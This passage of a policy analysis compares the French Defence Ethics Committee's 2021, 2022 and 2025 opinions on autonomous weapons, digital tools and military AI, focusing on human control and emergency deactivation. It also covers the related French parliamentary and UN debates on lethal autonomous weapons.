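The Committee returned to the subject of human control in two later opinions. In April 2022 it published *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants*, with five principles and 17 recommendations on the digital tools that soldiers use, including their own telephones. The opinion on AI followed in early 2025, with nine principles and 12 guidelines. The Committee presents both as following on from the opinion on weapons. The table compares the three opinions on the subjects most relevant to human control.

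| Subject | 2021: autonomous weapons | 2022: digital environment | 2025: artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | A principle without exception | The same, however digital the surroundings | The same, with a longer list of people who answer for the system |
| Legal review | A complete review for lethal weapons with decision-making autonomy | A call to define methods suited to digital tools | A full review whenever AI enters a system the forces use |
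| Testing | Qualification of critical functions | A guaranteed level for the human and the machine together | Tests tied to defined uses, with new checks as the system changes |
| Degraded conditions | A question for the legal review | Training to decide well when digital tools fail | Training to fight without AI |
| Emergency deactivation | Recommended on a condition (G17) | Absent from the principles and recommendations | Absent from the principles and guidelines |

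The most useful addition in 2022 is a recommendation on testing, in which the Comité d'éthique de la défense asks the ministry to define a guaranteed level of qualification for the human and the machine as one system, and to use it in training. A sentry tower with an excellent classifier could then fail its tests if the guards had stopped looking at the screen. The committee also wants engineers to design digital equipment as a human-machine system from the start, so that soldiers don't have to adapt to equipment designed without them in mind.

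The Committee also recommends that command assess how much human error it is ready to accept when a soldier's judgement of the context contradicts the system's result. The recommendation doesn't mention stopping a weapon, but it matters for that decision. Suppose a sergeant halts the base's swarm because he thinks it is about to attack a light aircraft, but the object is a hostile drone, which then damages a hangar. If his superiors punish him, the next sergeant will let the swarm carry on. Soldiers are more likely to use a stop button if command has decided in advance to accept some mistaken stops. The Committee returned to the idea in 2025, when it insisted that a soldier's doubts about a machine's results are legitimate.

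The 2022 opinion also recommends systematically weighing whether a superior should interfere in decisions one or even two levels below his own. Good digital links make such interference tempting, because a general at headquarters can see the same picture as the duty officer, though he may understand it less well. The recommendation doesn't distinguish between decisions to open fire and decisions to cease fire, although interference from above is less worrying when the decision is to cease fire.

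In 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee closed one of the largest gaps in its 2021 opinion, which had excluded decision support. It now stresses the need for a full legality review whenever the forces develop an AI technology or integrate it into one of their systems, particularly for identifying, classifying or firing on targets. This advice seems to cover DeMAIA, which detects people and equipment for a crew that may have to fight. The Committee adds that an AI technology is not a weapon in itself, so no treaty could prohibit it as an unlawful weapon, and only particular uses of it could be unlawful.

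The Committee was more relaxed about research in 2025 than in 2021, when it wanted a strict ethical framework around work on LAWS. Its later opinion asks for responsible research guided by ethical reflection, but says that the purpose and scope of research programmes "must remain open without stipulating any prohibitions". The Committee's reason, which it also gave in 2021, is that French forces need to know what an enemy could use.

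Le Grip went further in the June 2026 debate. In the amendment on doctrine, she and her colleagues attributed to the Committee the principle that research must stay free and that only uses need regulation. That omits P3, which rejects the manufacture and export of LAWS as well as their use. The Committee had meant to rule out a company building such a weapon for sale abroad, even if no French soldier ever used it. The deputies rejected a separate amendment by Le Grip on the freedom of research. Pribetich, who said he had been a researcher for nearly half a century, argued that giving laboratories the goal of developing autonomous systems will lead to killer robots.

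The Defence Ethics Committee's treatment of control also shifted a little. It said the ministry should define a "necessary and sufficient" level of human control without restricting what the system can do so much that its benefits are lost. That level depends on the condition of the soldiers, the transparency of the technology and how fast the situation changes. In 2021 the Committee had already let command choose the degree of control for each weapon, but it had not said so openly that too much control can sacrifice a system's benefits. An analyst who follows this advice could conclude that a stop device isn't worth the lost performance, or could recommend more control, for example if tired operators were missing errors.

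It is unclear why no later principle or guideline mentions deactivation. Both opinions cover a great deal of equipment that nobody needs to stop in an emergency, such as an application that identifies spare parts from a photograph. The Committee might not have wanted a general rule for that reason, but this explains less well why it gave no rule for the targeting systems and swarms on its own list. The closest it came in 2025 was to ask, as a question of robustness, whether a system that fails switches to a degraded mode and recovers its capabilities. That concerns how the machine behaves on its own. Under another guideline, soldiers should recognise when a failing AI function requires them to intervene, but the guideline doesn't specify the means they would use.

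Despite the silence, G17 seems to stand as the Committee wrote it, with its condition unexplained. In 2025 the Committee warned that military AI is a much broader subject than autonomous weapons and that the two should not be confused. It also quoted the 2021 opinion as a text still in force.

### An opinion without a second edition

Guideline G1 calls for regular updating of the 2021 opinion, and the Comité d'éthique de la défense gave the same advice about its 2022 text. There the Committee explained that digital technology changes very quickly, while a complex weapon system can take decades to design and bring into service. It therefore set no time horizon for its reflections and asked for periodic reviews instead.

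The Defence Ethics Committee's opinion on AI lists the committee's earlier publications, which include no revised opinion on autonomous weapons. The list follows the 2021 opinion with those on the digital environment, ethics in military training, the defence of space and the role of civilians in defence. The preamble dates the 2021 opinion to 29 April, and the rule quoted from paragraph 128 matches the published text, so the date of 6 January 2021 in two footnotes doesn't seem to refer to an earlier version.

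The Committee had not met G1 by early 2025, at least if updating means revising the opinion itself. The two later opinions did the same job for decision support, training and testing, but not for questions that only arise with weapons, such as what a munition should do when it loses its link, whether software may learn during a mission, or when emergency deactivation is advisable.

The Committee had good reasons to reopen those questions. In 2025 it observed that the wars in Ukraine and the Near East show how quickly military operations are changing, and that both the operational advantages and the risks of equipment with AI have become visible there. For example, the Committee could have said in a new edition whether it still considered constant communication realistic after the jamming in Ukraine.

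Revising the opinion will also become harder as the members who wrote it leave. Eleven of the 18 members listed for 2020 to 2023 were still on the Committee after the changes of March 2023, although Jeangène Vilmer and General Bentégeat had left. Members serve for three years and the minister may reappoint them once. If the eleven served second terms on that timetable, they reached their limit around March 2026. New members might look at the old conditions more critically, but they would have to work out from the text what a phrase such as *si c'est opportun* meant.

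### France's position at the United Nations

France put lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2013, before the Defence Ethics Committee existed. In June 2021, Jeangène Vilmer expected the Committee's opinion to attract attention, partly because France would chair the convention's review conference that December. He thought states would find it easier to agree on common rules as more of them published clear and detailed policies.

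The double approach that the ministry described to Tabarot fits the Committee's principle P6, which only protects partially autonomous weapons under human command from a ban. The ministry also wants to regulate how states develop and use these weapons, but it did not say what the rules should contain. Its answer does not mention interrupting or deactivating a weapon. Tabarot had listed technical malfunctions and cyberattacks among her worries, but her question was about diplomatic initiatives, so it would be unfair to read much into the omission.

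France has also supported work outside the CCW. In *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*, Le Gall (2024) asked the foreign ministry how France would vote on a United Nations resolution about autonomous weapons, and whether it would agree to move the subject out of the CCW, which he considered paralysed. In its reply of 10 December 2024, published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said that France had voted for the resolution, put forward by Austria and other states, and had taken an active part in the negotiations. According to the ministry, the negotiations produced a compromise that helped the text win the widest possible support.

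Voting for a General Assembly resolution is much easier, however, than agreeing to a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can prevent negotiations from opening. According to Pribetich, the group of government experts produced a working text on 12 May 2025, and several states supported continuing on that basis at the September 2025 session. Formal negotiations on a binding instrument had still not begun when he reported in June 2026, and the group's mandate expires at the end of 2026.

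The deputies disagreed about what to do next. Le Grip wanted the resolution to support only the work in the CCW. She argued in her amendments that a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a treaty without the main developers of autonomous weapons would achieve little and might weaken the talks in Geneva. Pribetich replied that after 13 years of discussion the willing states should move ahead together, as others had done with anti-personnel mines. Saintoul called the French position hypocritical, saying that Russia's refusal in a forum that requires unanimity gives France an excuse to do nothing.

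Le Grip is right that a treaty without the major military powers would not affect the most dangerous programmes. But her argument is weaker against a rule about stopping weapons than against a ban. An army may be at a disadvantage if it gives up a weapon its enemy keeps, but it usually benefits from being able to recall its own munitions, even if the enemy can't do the same. France could adopt and publish such a rule without waiting for the Geneva talks. Saintoul similarly asked why France did not try to spread its own doctrine.

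The European affairs committee adopted a text that invites the government to promote negotiations within the CCW at the conference of states parties in November 2026, based on the May 2025 text. It also calls for an international conference where like-minded states would declare their intention to negotiate. Le Grip tried unsuccessfully to remove that call, but the deputies accepted her proposal to delete two paragraphs that sought action from the European Union.

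### Effective or appropriate control

The closest thing to a discussion of G17 came in a dispute over whether to call human control "effective" or "appropriate". The draft resolution stated that France's commitments imply "effective" human control over any decision to use lethal force. Le Grip proposed "appropriate" instead. In her view, "effective" suggests that a person intervenes directly and continuously throughout the mission, while "appropriate" leaves the flexibility that the French double approach needs.

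Pribetich rejected the change and explained what he meant by effective control. The person in charge:

- understands well enough how the system works and where its limits lie;
- can monitor its results and detect its errors;
- has the time and the means to intervene;
- has the power to modify, ignore or stop its decisions or actions.

He took the definition from the broader debate on AI, and pointed out that the European Union's AI Act already requires effective human oversight for certain high-risk civilian systems. The Act doesn't apply to military systems. The deputies kept the word "effective" in the resolution but included none of the four conditions.

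Pribetich's conditions don't require the continuous intervention that worried Le Grip, because an officer can have the power to stop a drone without ever using it. But they are still demanding. An underwater drone ordered to stay silent for two hours would fail the third condition while silent, and so would a gun that must destroy a missile in a few seconds. The joint staff accepts planned silence, and the Committee accepted partially autonomous weapons largely because of their speed. If the government applied Pribetich's definition to every moment of a mission, it would have to give up some of the weapons that the 2021 opinion was meant to allow.

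"Appropriate" has the opposite problem, since an army could call almost any arrangement appropriate, including one in which nobody could intervene. The government could avoid both problems by stating which weapons need a working stop command, how quickly it must act and who may approve an exception. Parly promised "sufficient" control in May 2021. In its March 2026 answer, the ministry described its double approach without mentioning human control.
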